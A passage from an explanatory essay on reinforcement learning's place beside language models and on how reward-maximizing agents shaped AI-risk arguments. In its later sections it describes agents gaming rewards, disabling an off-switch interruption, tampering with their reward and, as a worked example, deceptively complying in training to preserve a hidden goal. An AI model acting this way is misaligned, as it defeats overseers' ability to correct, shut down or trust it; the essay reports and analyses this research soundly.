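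This is very close to what OpenAI wanted from Universe, but the agent now starts from a language model, so it sometimes succeeds at a task before any reinforcement learning. Office software also suits it better than Flash games did, because a spreadsheet doesn't change while the agent is computing its next click.

Practice is still slow, however. DeepSeek had not used large-scale reinforcement learning much for software engineering because each attempt took so long to evaluate, and R1 was not much better at it than DeepSeek's earlier model V3. Someone also has to build the environments, a difficulty that Leibo and his co-authors described in 2019 as the "problem problem", and make sure that a model can pass the check only by doing the task. Start-ups such as Mechanize specialize in this work. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more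 than $1 billion on training environments over the following year.

### What the agents can do

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. It estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve that relates this time to an agent's chance of success (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). The agent's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A horizon of ten hours means that the agent succeeds about half the time on tasks that take an expert ten hours, however long the agent itself takes.

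The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 it had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, mostly in software, and was doubling about every 3.6 months. Models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on its coding and optimization tasks.

The trend is more certain than the exact number of hours. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under different assumptions. But people vary a lot in how long they take to complete a task, and a systematic error as large as that variation would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. For a horizon of 27 hours, the range would be about 12 to 62 hours.

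Agents do less well at work that is hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of them useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons estimated from METR's tasks with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's.

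### Does this vindicate the original expectation?

These uneven results support part of the 2016 view. When Epoch AI studied whether progress had accelerated, it found the speed-up concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check and laboratories have focused their reinforcement learning. This doesn't prove that rewards caused the speed-up, since laboratories also collected more data for those subjects, but R1-Zero is direct evidence that rewards can produce a large gain. DeepMind and OpenAI were right that trial and error could take a network well beyond imitation, and OpenAI was also right that a computer with a screen and keyboard would make a good training ground.

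People who expected general AI to arrive as deep reinforcement-learning agents were wrong about where generality would come from. AlphaGo Zero gained nearly all of its skill from self-play and search, whereas R1-Zero started from a model pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, and reinforcement learning improved its use of what it had already learned. Even if the second stage creates abilities that pretraining did not supply, as the replies to Yue and colleagues suggest, nobody has shown that it could replace pretraining. Silver's formula of reinforcement learning plus deep learning describes the second stage well, but it omits the pretraining on text that made it possible for the model to earn rewards.

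## Programmes that still put reinforcement learning first

Some researchers who developed reinforcement learning think pretraining on text is the wrong foundation. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on the method, calls language models a "dead end" for superintelligence, according to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026). David Silver left DeepMind in January 2026 to build a learner that starts without human data. John Carmack, known for programming the video games Doom and Quake, founded Keen Technologies, whose agents learn to play Atari games using a physical joystick.

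None of them denies that language models are useful. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast, Sutton called the models an amazing scientific breakthrough in the skillful use of language, a skill he estimated to be "20 percent or a quarter of intelligence". He gave no measurement, and any such fraction depends on how one divides intelligence. He thinks the missing parts include learning that never stops, concepts the agent forms for itself, and planning with those concepts.

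Sutton's case rests on his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", which argues that methods that scale with computation, above all search and learning, eventually beat methods that rely on researchers' knowledge. He considers language models an example of both kinds of method. They turned an enormous amount of computation into ability, but they depend on human text, which is finite. He expects something that learns from its own experience to overtake them, though he told his audience at MIT that "we just have to see".

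He also thinks learning from correct answers is a poor model of how animals learn. A teacher can tell a child that the capital of France is Paris, but nobody can tell the child which muscles to move to pronounce it. Sonya Huang, one of the podcast's hosts, objected that school teaches people by giving them correct answers, and Sutton replied that school accounts for a tiny fraction of what they learn. When she added that squirrels jump well but can't prove theorems, he answered that proving theorems and playing chess look advanced but are fairly easy for computers, whereas seeing and moving are hard. His argument is strong for movement but weaker for abstract knowledge, much of which language models have learned without a body.

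### A world too big to learn in advance

Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed argue that agents need to learn constantly because the world is always vastly more complex than any agent in it, a claim they call the big world hypothesis. This is partly because the world contains other agents, and two equally complex minds can't fully model each other. An agent's knowledge is therefore a rough approximation, and the best approximation depends on which part of the world the agent is in.

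Suppose an agent can store only one number, its estimate of how long a delivery takes. Deliveries take 10 minutes in town and 30 in the country, and the agent makes 20 deliveries in one place before moving to the other. If it learns the average time, 20 minutes, and then stops learning, it is off by 10 minutes on every delivery. If it keeps moving its estimate halfway toward the latest delivery time, it is off by about 20 minutes on the first delivery after a move, then by 10, then by 5, and its average error is about 2 minutes.

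A larger agent could store both numbers and wouldn't have to relearn anything. The hypothesis is that no agent is ever large enough to do this for everything it meets.

A language model can adapt to new information in its prompt, as GPT-3 did when it fitted unfamiliar numerical rules. Javed accepts this but objects that the weights stay fixed, so the model can use new information only in ways it has already learned. He contrasts the model with people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. They can't walk at first, but over two or three years they learn to by watching their feet. Nobody knows how much of such relearning a long enough prompt could replace.

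Sutton calls training on synthetic data, which many laboratories use to add to a limited supply of text, "a big mistake". A program that generates data captures only a small part of the world, and a person has to decide which data are good. To train a drone to navigate by echoes like a bat, experts must first work out what data to generate, whereas the drone could learn from its own flights. Huang pointed out that self-driving companies train successfully in simulators. Javed answered that engineers have to keep correcting those simulators against the real world, and that an agent should build and correct its own. This argument is about the cost of human work and doesn't show that simulators fail where companies can afford them.

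### Learning without forgetting

Today's networks are bad at learning continually. Training on something new overwrites what they learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Carmack (2025), *UpperBound 25 talk notes*, describes an agent that masters one game, spends millions of steps on others and then returns to the first. It starts again at close to random play, although it relearns the game faster than it first learned it. Networks can also lose plasticity, meaning that after long training they become worse at learning anything new. Carmack sees a related problem in Gato, which learned an unfamiliar Atari game less well than a network starting from random weights.

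Sutton's first remedy is to give every weight its own step size, the number that sets how far each correction moves it. In the simplest case, where a network's output y is a weighted sum of its inputs, the update is

wᵢ ← wᵢ + αᵢ(y* − y)xᵢ

where y* is the correct output, xᵢ is an input, wᵢ is its weight and αᵢ is its step size. Suppose the correct output is 10, the network predicts 6, and it has two inputs, both equal to 1. One is informative and the other is noise. With a step size of 0.1 for both, each weight rises by 0.4, so half the correction goes to the noise. With step sizes of 0.19 and 0.01, the weights rise by 0.76 and 0.04. The prediction improves to 6.8 either way, but in the second case the network has learned almost nothing false.

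The agent has to learn the step sizes too. IDBD, a method Sutton published in 1992, raises a weight's step size when its recent corrections point the same way and lowers it when they cancel out. Weights that hold settled knowledge end up with tiny step sizes, so new examples change them little. The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack* reports that Sutton and Javed have extended the method to neural networks, and that in their tests it found the real pattern where noise caused standard training to miss it.

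The second remedy is continual backpropagation, which Sutton and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024. Ordinary training gives a network random weights once, at the start, and Sutton says training uses up the variety this creates. Continual backpropagation keeps adding a few units with new random weights, and normal training then tests whether they are useful.

Sutton told Sequoia Capital that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the right algorithm. He was more careful at MIT, where he said the field had needed reliable continual learning for 40 years and still didn't have it. The two remedies don't strengthen the case for learning from reward in particular. Javed thinks they would also work for language models if a laboratory trained a new one from scratch, so that it could learn its step sizes along with everything else.

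### The Alberta Plan

*The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski, 2022) sets out a programme for the following five to ten years. Its proposed agent starts simple and becomes complex only through long contact with a complex world. The agent learns from its ordinary experience of observations, actions and rewards, never from a special training set. It has no separate training period and does everything, including learning, planning and inventing new concepts, at every moment of its operation.

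The plan has twelve steps, which researchers can work on in parallel:

| Steps | What the agent should be able to do |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Keep learning from a changing stream of examples, first with given features and then with features it builds itself |
| 3–6 | Predict and control what happens to it in tasks that never end |
| 7–9 | Plan with a learned model, and choose what to plan about |
| 10 | Set itself subtasks and learn to solve them |
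| 11 | Keep replacing features and subtasks that turn out to be useless |
| 12 | Help a person or another agent to think and decide |

Sutton considers step 2 almost the most important step, because the agent needs it to keep its model of the world up to date. In 2026 he said it was still unsolved.

Some habits of reinforcement-learning research may also hinder the plan. In *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Bowling and Elelimy (2025) argue that four of the field's foundations work against continual learning. One is the search for an optimal policy, which makes little sense if the world is too big for any agent to act optimally. Another is judging agents mainly by their expected sum of rewards, although that sum is central to Sutton's reward hypothesis.

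### OaK, step by step

Step 11 of the plan is an agent design called OaK, for "options and knowledge". An option is a way of acting together with a rule for when to stop, such as walking until you reach a door. Knowledge here means predictions about where options lead. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), an abstract published by Alberta's AI institute, lists five stages by which the agent builds its own concepts. For a robot that gets a reward for serving tea, they might look like this:

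1. It constructs a feature from things it already senses, such as "the kettle is full".
2. It turns the feature into a subtask: get to a situation where the kettle is full.
3. It learns an option that solves the subtask, by carrying the kettle to the tap and stopping when it is full.
4. It learns a model of the option, which predicts how things will stand when the option ends and how much reward it will collect on the way.
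5. It plans with these models, chaining "fill the kettle", "boil it" and "fetch a cup" without considering each movement of its arm.

The subtask includes the ordinary rewards. Suppose the robot gets a bonus of 5 for a full kettle. A careful route to the tap has a reward of −1, for a total of 4, while a shortcut that smashes a vase has a reward of −8, for a total of −3. The robot therefore learns to take the careful route.

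The models in stage 4 are meant to avoid what Sutton calls the one-step trap, the belief that an agent can predict the distant future by repeatedly predicting the next moment. If the robot predicts ten moments a second and gets each right 99% of the time, it has only a 5% chance of getting every moment in half a minute right. A model of the option predicts the full kettle directly, without predicting each moment in between.

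An OaK agent then keeps checking which features are useful. If planning never uses "fill the kettle", the agent drops that feature, along with its subtask, option and model, and tries another. The agent can combine the surviving features into more abstract ones, so nobody has to decide in advance which concepts it will need. At MIT, Sutton showed a video of a baby moving from toy to toy as an example of a learner that sets its own problems.

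Nobody has built this at scale. According to one attendee's notes, *NeurIPS 2025* (2025), Sutton opened a talk on OaK at a large machine-learning conference in December 2025 by saying he would share no results. He told the MIT audience that he couldn't show large examples mainly because reliable continual learning was lacking.

Sutton also told Sequoia Capital that the field had no example of an agent learning a model and then planning with it, though he suspected there might be a counterexample. MuZero is one, since it learned models of Go and Atari games and planned with them. Javed narrowed the claim to models built on abstractions the agent discovers for itself, whereas MuZero's model advanced one action at a time.

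In 2026, Sutton and Javed left Keen to found Oak Lab, which aims to build such an agent. They want a mind with a trillion parameters that learns in real time on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses. Javed concedes that this is impossible today because storing the parameters alone would probably take more than 20 watts. Sutton reasons that hardware improves about a hundredfold in ten years, so an agent that needed 2,000 watts now would need 20 by then, but this assumes that somebody already knows how to build the 2,000-watt agent.

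### From simulation to experience

Silver and Sutton had made a version of this argument together in 2025. They divide the recent history of AI into an era of simulation, when agents mastered games but couldn't move on to open-ended problems, and an era of human data, when systems became general but lost the ability to discover knowledge for themselves. They expect an era of experience to combine the strengths of both.

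"Welcome to the Era of Experience" describes agents that would learn from one long stream of events instead of short conversations. A health assistant, for instance, could follow someone's sleep and exercise for months and learn which advice helped. The agents' rewards would come from the consequences of their actions. If an expert judges an agent's cake recipes only by reading them, the agent can never find a recipe better than the expert can recognize, but it can find one if people eat the cakes and report how they tasted. The paper adds that a network trained only on the thought of 5,000 years ago might have explained physics through spirits, and that only contact with the world could have corrected it.

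Their best example is DeepMind's AlphaProof, which reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. It first trained on about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more, a thousand times as many, with the help of a proof-checking program. But it started from human data, and it worked in a field where answers can be checked as reliably as a game of Go can be scored.

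AlphaProof therefore supports the claim that experience can become the larger source of skill, as the results of DeepSeek's R1-Zero also suggest, but it doesn't support leaving out human data. Silver and Sutton wrote in 2025 that existing technology, with the right algorithms, was already a powerful enough foundation. By the time he launched Oak Lab, Sutton was calling current deep learning "weak and inefficient" and in need of fundamentally new ideas, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab*.

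### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver's start-up, Ineffable Intelligence, aims to rely more purely on reinforcement learning. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by Sequoia Capital, one of the company's investors, sums up the method as "No pre-training. No imitation." It describes a "superlearner" that will discover all knowledge through its own experience, from basic movements to intellectual breakthroughs.

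In April 2026, the London company Ineffable Intelligence raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest first funding round ever in Europe, according to Kahn (2026), *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*. Three of the six cofounders who joined that year, Chris Apps, Wojciech Czarnecki and Junhyuk Oh, had worked with Silver on AlphaStar. Oh, who runs reinforcement learning at Ineffable, also led DeepMind's 2025 work on a program that discovers learning algorithms. That project fits the bitter lesson because it replaced hand-designed rules with one found through computation.

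Most of what is publicly known about Ineffable's method is what it will leave out. Sequoia Capital mentions a world "built to teach" the agent, but that phrase doesn't specify who will build the world, what the agent will be rewarded for, or how it will find its first rewards. The same problems stopped Universe and limited XLand. AlphaStar avoided the problem of finding first rewards by imitating human games before it practiced, so the AlphaStar veterans at Ineffable are attempting something harder than they did at DeepMind.

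### A robot with a joystick

Carmack founded Keen in 2022 and raised $20 million in its first round. Dallas Innovates reported that he and Sutton were aiming for a prototype by 2030 that shows "AGI signs of life". Carmack chose not to work on language models because plenty of people already were, and because he thinks an agent should learn from a stream of interaction, as animals do.

He thinks research on Atari games is unfinished. Researchers usually give an agent 200 million frames per game, which is more than a month of nonstop play, and most simulators pause while the agent chooses an action. In *Physical Atari*, Javed, Modayil and colleagues built a version that doesn't pause. A camera watches a screen, and three motors move an ordinary joystick and press its button. The system costs under $1,000 and takes about 165 milliseconds to respond, which is close to a person's reaction time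 and to the delay that caused problems in Universe. Javed and colleagues avoided Universe's problems with reading scores by displaying each reward as a square barcode next to the game.

The agent learned six games from scratch, training for five and a half hours at a time, and improved at all of them. The runs took about 145 hours in total, and nobody had to step in. The researchers then moved the trained agents to a second robot of the same design, where the agents did worse in every game. In Pong, the paddle moved in the right direction but kept narrowly missing the ball. The agents improved in the two games where the researchers let them continue learning on the new robot.

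This is a good small demonstration of the big world hypothesis, since even two copies of one machine differ enough to matter. It's equally good evidence that such agents are brittle, like the one that failed at Breakout after researchers moved its paddle. The agents also relied on replaying stored experience many times. Oak Lab wants to do without stored experience, but Carmack doubts that an agent can learn varied tasks over several days if it stores nothing.

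### Slow experience and few results

The obvious objection is that these agents need too much experience. A month of Atari play is easy to simulate, but a company or a hospital can't supply millions of trials. Silver and Sutton reply that agents can now practise on computers, and that the world is full of measurable signals, from exam results to energy use. They concede that some experience can't be hurried, because testing a new drug takes time however clever the agent is. Sutton adds that an artificial agent has to learn something only once, because anyone can then copy it and the copies can continue learning from there.

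This camp has also built nothing nearly as broad as a language model. Javed answers that a new approach must do worse before it can do better, and that the large laboratories are too tied to their products to accept that. He may be right, but supporters of any approach that doesn't work could say the same. Carmack has proposed a fairer test, in which one agent cycles through a set of games without being told which it is playing, and only its scores in the last cycle count. To do well, it would have to learn quickly, remember old games and use them to learn new ones. He thinks the agent should at least beat the best agents that learn each game from scratch.

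Agents built on language models keep taking on longer tasks, and systems built on these models have proved theorems that had been open for decades. The Decoder reports that Sutton thinks generative AI can't make real discoveries because it can't judge its own output. The proofs show that this is wrong as a claim about whole systems built on language models. Sutton could correctly reply that such systems also learned from rewards for correct answers, but pretraining still wasn't a dead end for them.

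Javed's position is milder than that phrase suggests. He told Sequoia Capital that developers can do as much pretraining as they like, but that he objects to freezing the model afterwards. That practice is beginning to change. The coding tool Cursor has updated models based on its users' behavior, though in large batches pooled from many people, whereas Javed wants each user to be able to teach their own copy.

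Carmack is the most open about the risk that the approach is unnecessary. He wonders whether someone could just ask a language model to learn an environment it has never seen. If that worked, he writes, it would be an important bitter lesson for traditional reinforcement learning, even if the learning were "grotesquely inefficient".

### Critics who don't start from reward

Yann LeCun has also raised over a billion dollars for a laboratory that sets language models aside. The Next Web groups him with Sutton and Silver as people who think a machine should learn from experience, as a child does. But LeCun expects most of that learning to come from predicting raw data such as video, and in his cake analogy reward was only the cherry. Sutton thinks reward defines the agent's goal, and that a prediction is worth keeping only if it helps the agent reach that goal. Gary Marcus disagrees with both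 because he wants developers to build in more of the knowledge that Sutton wants to leave out.

If LeCun succeeded and models that predict video overtook models that predict text, Sutton would have been right about the limits of language, but not necessarily about putting reinforcement learning first. It could still be the second stage of training, after prediction.

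## How the reinforcement-learning picture shaped arguments about risk

Sutton and Silver want agents that keep getting better at earning reward. Researchers who worried about AI risk asked what such an agent would do if people got in its way. Between about 2014 and 2020, their main argument had four steps:

1. A general AI will choose its actions to maximize some objective.
2. The objective will differ, at least slightly, from what its designers want.
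3. Whatever the objective is, a strong maximizer can usually achieve more by gaining resources, staying switched on and keeping its objective unchanged.
4. It will therefore resist attempts to correct it or shut it down.

### An argument older than deep reinforcement learning

Most of this came from theory. Steve Omohundro's paper "The Basic AI Drives" appeared in 2008, five years before DeepMind's Atari agent, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom called the third step instrumental convergence. He argued that agents with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same instrumental goals, which are goals pursued as a means to another goal.

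In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler, who disagreed with much of Nick Bostrom's argument, lists Bostrom's examples of instrumental goals: self-preservation, keeping one's goals, greater intelligence, better technology, and more resources. He also recalls an example from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which a machine whose only goal is to play the best possible game of chess could turn everything it can reach into chess-playing hardware.

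This argument requires only an agent that plans ahead and always has a use for more resources, whether or not it was trained by reward. Deep reinforcement learning gave people a reason to expect that laboratories would build one. Silver's agents maximized reward by design, and if the reward hypothesis was right, a designer could express any purpose as a reward to maximize. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo (2019) wrote that many machine-learning researchers expected superhuman general AI to come from training such agents in simulated worlds. The method also made the second step concrete, because the objective was now code that somebody could get wrong.

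### The boat race and five problems

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. People usually try to finish ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI had assumed that a high score would reflect finishing the race. Instead, the agent circled in a lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but scored on average 20% higher than human players.

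DeepMind (2020) traced the mistake in CoastRunners to a shaping reward, an extra reward for progress toward the real goal. Such a reward is safe if the agent loses as much by moving away from the goal as it gained by moving toward it, because it then earns nothing by going in a circle. In CoastRunners the agent earned more points with every circle, so circling was the best policy under OpenAI's reward.

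The boat example is good evidence that designers can choose a wrong objective without noticing. It provides no evidence about whether an agent would resist shutdown or acquire resources, because the boat could do nothing outside its game.

Six months earlier, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, had set out a research agenda on accidents of this kind. They illustrated five problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

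| Problem | What might go wrong |
|---|---|
| Side effects | The robot knocks over a vase because this lets it clean faster |
| Reward hacking | It earns reward for seeing no mess, so it closes its eyes |
| Scalable oversight | It throws away someone's phone, because nobody has time to check every decision |
| Safe exploration | It experiments by putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet |
| Distributional shift | It uses office cleaning methods on a factory floor, where they are dangerous |

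If a robot's reward doesn't account for a vase, the robot will break it to finish a second sooner. Penalizing any change to the room would discourage this, but the robot would then also try to stop other people from changing things.

Amodei and colleagues avoided scenarios about superintelligence, which they thought could lead to unnecessary speculation. They expected reinforcement learning to make accidents a more important problem, because an agent and its environment constantly affect each other. But they also cited a case that didn't involve reinforcement learning, in which an evolutionary algorithm meant to design a timekeeping circuit instead produced a radio that picked up regular signals from a nearby computer.

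### An off switch on a grid

DeepMind's *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) turned several such problems into small tests. Each test has a reward, which the agent receives, and a hidden performance score, which measures what the designers want.

In the off-switch test, the agent crosses a warehouse to reach a goal worth 50 points, losing 1 point per step. The shortest route passes through a cell where, half the time, an interruption holds the agent in place until the episode ends at 100 steps. The agent can disable the interruption by stepping on a button, but this makes the route longer. Suppose the direct route takes 8 steps and the route over the button takes 12:

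| Route | Reward without interruption | Reward with interruption | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 42 | −100 | −29 |
| Over the button | 38 | Cannot happen | 38 |

An agent that maximizes reward will use the button. But the performance score counts only episodes without an interruption, so the direct route scores higher, with 42 against 38 for using the button.

Leike and his co-authors trained an actor-critic agent, A2C, which learned to disable the interruption, and Rainbow, the successor to DQN, which was indifferent to it. An interruption replaces the agent's chosen move with a different one, and Rainbow's training program recorded the replacement. The bad result therefore counted against the replacement move, and Rainbow's estimate of the direct route's value stayed high.

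Whether an agent learns to avoid shutdown depends on the learning algorithm as well as the reward. The A2C algorithm needed many interrupted episodes to learn to avoid shutdown, whereas Bostrom worried about an agent that would foresee a shutdown before experiencing one.

### Taking control of the reward

Sutton and Barto's textbook puts the reward calculation outside the agent's control. In the real world, a sensor or chip has to do that calculation, and a capable agent might find a way to tamper with it, a problem researchers call wireheading.

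In another gridworld, the agent earns reward for each tomato plant that looks watered, and it can make every plant look watered by putting a bucket over its head. Both A2C and Rainbow learned to use the bucket. Leike and colleagues conceded that the test might seem unfair, since the agent has no way to know that the bucket isn't a clever way to water the plants, as a sprinkler would be.

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argued that a sufficiently advanced agent would tamper with its reward under a few assumptions. (Marcus Hutter had also co-written the 2007 definition of intelligence with Legg.) Suppose somebody types a score into a computer every evening to tell a household robot how tidy the house is. The robot's goal might be a tidy house or a high number in the computer. Every evening's score fits both possibilities, and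 no observation can rule out the second. A robot that gives weight to the second possibility has a reason to seize the keyboard and then stop anyone from taking it back.

In *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article for general readers in The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter concluded that deploying such an agent "would likely be incompatible with the continued survival of humanity". They had concerns about every remedy they discussed, including agents that imitate people and agents that consider only the near future. A few years earlier, Hutter had co-written a more hopeful report with Everitt. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (2018) described ways to remove each source of misalignment it identified.

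Other researchers doubt that reinforcement learning produces agents that seek reward. Bostrom had written that reinforcement-learning methods "typically involve creating a system that seeks to maximize a reward signal". Alex Turner called this "nonsense" in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024). During training, the reward determines how strongly the program adjusts the network's weights, but the network need not represent the reward or pursue it. AlphaZero, for instance, still plays to win in matches where no training program rewards it. Drexler had made a similar point in 2019.

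Turner also objected to using the boat race as an early example of wireheading. The boat went in circles because training had directly reinforced circling. That explanation would not cover an agent that took over its own reward channel without ever having been rewarded for doing so.

This is a strong objection to the idea that training by reward always produces reward seekers. Cohen and his co-authors analyzed an idealized agent that plans to achieve whatever it believes its goal to be, so the objection doesn't refute their argument. But their conclusion matters in practice only if training produces a similar agent.

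### Training for one goal and getting another

A trained agent might pursue something other than its reward. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) considered networks that search through possible plans and choose the one that scores best by some internal standard, and called them mesa-optimizers. Training would produce both the search and the standard in such a network, whereas AlphaGo's programmers built its search and knew what it was for.

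An agent might earn reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. It could learn to look for doors or for red things, and both would earn full reward. In a new maze with blue doors and red furniture, an agent that looks for red things would skillfully navigate to the furniture. Inner alignment means giving a network the same goal as its reward, while outer alignment means choosing a reward that matches what people want.

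Hubinger and colleagues thought that varied tasks would favor networks that search. In their simplified model, training can supply a total amount of improvement P and has to divide it among N kinds of situation. If the network can search, it gains an extra amount x in every situation, but building the search uses up f(x) of the total. Each situation then gets

(P − f(x))/N + x

Suppose training has 1,000 units of optimization to divide equally among the kinds of situation an agent faces. Building a search procedure uses 300 of those units but adds the equivalent of 20 to each kind of situation. With 10 kinds, each gets 100 units without the search and 70 + 20 = 90 with it. With 100 kinds, each gets 10 without it and 7 + 20 = 27 with it. If this model is right, the variety that was supposed to make agents general would also make them more likely to search for ways to achieve goals of their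 own. RL² had already shown that a network can learn a learning procedure.

The most worrying possibility is deceptive alignment, in which a network behaves well during training only to keep training from changing its different goal. For example, an agent might want to reach corner B of a grid when training rewards it for reaching corner A. It will play two rounds in training and three afterwards. If it goes to B in the first round, training changes its goal, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both training rounds, it keeps its goal and can reach B in all three later rounds. To do this, the agent would have to know what training rewards, care about later rounds, and expect training to end. Hubinger and colleagues had no real example of deceptive alignment, and they wrote that the systems of 2019 did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers.

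Experiments soon confirmed a simpler part of the idea. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game where it dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

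According to *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in this way got a randomly placed coin in 59% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The first agent was probably collecting most of these coins by accident.

Unlike the boat-race agent, which earned a high score from a bad reward, the CoinRun agent had a correct reward but earned little of it in the new levels. Langosco and colleagues found the same problem in a maze where the agent used keys to open chests and earned reward only for the chests. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers made keys plentiful, the agent still went out of its way to collect them all, including ones it couldn't use.

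The CoinRun problem was easy to fix. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels helped greatly, and *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that varying its position within the last fifth of the level was enough. But a designer can make these changes only after realizing that the agent might confuse the coin with the end of the level.

It's also unclear how much of a goal the agent had. Its value function gave the highest values to places next to the final wall. Yet when the researchers made that wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got that far. It may only have had a habit of moving right, and Langosco and his co-authors stressed that they had not demonstrated a mesa-optimizer.

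### Which claims need reinforcement learning

| Claim | Does it need reinforcement learning? |
|---|---|
| General AI will maximize an objective | No, but reinforcement learning made it seem likely |
| The objective will be slightly wrong | No, as the circuit that became a radio shows |
| A strong maximizer will seek resources and stay switched on | No, it needs planning and an open-ended goal |
| It will resist correction | No, though A2C learned a simple form of this from reward |
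| It will take over its reward channel | Mostly yes, because there must be a signal to take over |
| Training will give it a different goal | No, though the first experiments used reinforcement learning |

Most of the argument could therefore be made without reinforcement learning, but it would need another reason to expect an agent with open-ended goals. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) noted in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* that most earlier writing had relied on abstract concepts, particularly from classical AI.

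### Drexler's services

Drexler questioned whether general AI would be a single agent. In his 2019 report, he predicted that companies would develop many AI services, each for a limited task, and that these services would together do everything a general AI could do. They could even automate AI research without any one system having to improve itself.

Drexler drew on Bostrom's own argument that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. If so, a superintelligent system can have a limited goal, such as translating one sentence. Acquiring resources or preventing its own shutdown wouldn't help it translate the sentence, and training could penalize the wasted effort. Drexler thought that practically all useful tasks have similar limits, and that reinforcement learning could train systems to do them.

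He didn't think this made AI safe. His example was a system with internet access, trained by reinforcement learning to maximize the flow of money into certain accounts. It might bet against a company's shares and then crash a power grid.

Ngo agreed with Drexler that services would probably replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AI. But he argued that powerful services would be hard to make safe individually, and that weak ones would be hard to combine into something that could compete with a unified agent. He thought many tasks don't divide neatly, and gave the example of writing his reply, which required him to keep Drexler's whole view in mind. He couldn't see how separate services for understanding ideas and writing essays would share that work.

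He also expected companies to remove people from the process to save time. A company has little reason to keep a chief executive who can no longer improve on an AI's strategy. It may then put a single AI in charge of the other services and give it the open-ended goal of maximizing shareholder value.

Drexler's argument shows that high intelligence alone doesn't give a system a reason to seek resources or resist shutdown, but not that people will give AI only limited tasks. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that an AI with an unlimited goal like maximizing shareholder value would be dangerous, and considered this threat more relevant than the others.

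## What language models changed in the arguments about risk

Bostrom's argument begins with an AI that maximizes an objective. GPT-3 continued whatever text it received and didn't seem to have an objective. Irpan saw no agency in it, and by 2022 several alignment researchers were asking how much of the argument applied to the systems that laboratories were building.

### One network, many characters

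A language model will write a plan for crossing a border when it continues a story about a smuggler, and a plan for catching the smuggler when the story is about a customs officer. According to the simulator view, which became influential in 2022, the network simulates these characters but need not share any of their goals, since pretraining only made it good at predicting text. Soon after GPT-3 came out, the philosopher David Chalmers had compared it to a chameleon that can take the shape of many different agents.

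AlphaZero's chess network served the single goal of winning in every game. A language model gets much of its goal from the prompt, and the next prompt can supply the opposite goal. Pretraining also gives it no practice in protecting itself. Its predictions during pretraining never change the text that follows, so training doesn't reward it for steering the story. For example, if villains usually die in the last chapter, training rewards the model for predicting that this villain will die too.

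A character simulated by a language model can still do damage. If a program carries out the commands that a simulated smuggler writes, it makes little difference that the network itself does not have the goal of smuggling. Developers also train their models further after pretraining, which makes the models much more likely to simulate some characters than others.

The old argument also assumed that people would struggle to tell a machine what they wanted. Language models learn from text what people usually mean. In *Foom & Doom 2*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes writes that people who work on these models now almost joke about the old worry that a request for paperclips would end in disaster. Ngo and colleagues mention that InstructGPT was trained to follow instructions in English but also followed them in French, which suggests that it had learned something general about doing what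 people ask. But they point out that a model doesn't choose its own goals. Training reinforces whatever earns reward, even if the model understands that its developers wanted something else.

### What a reward does to a network

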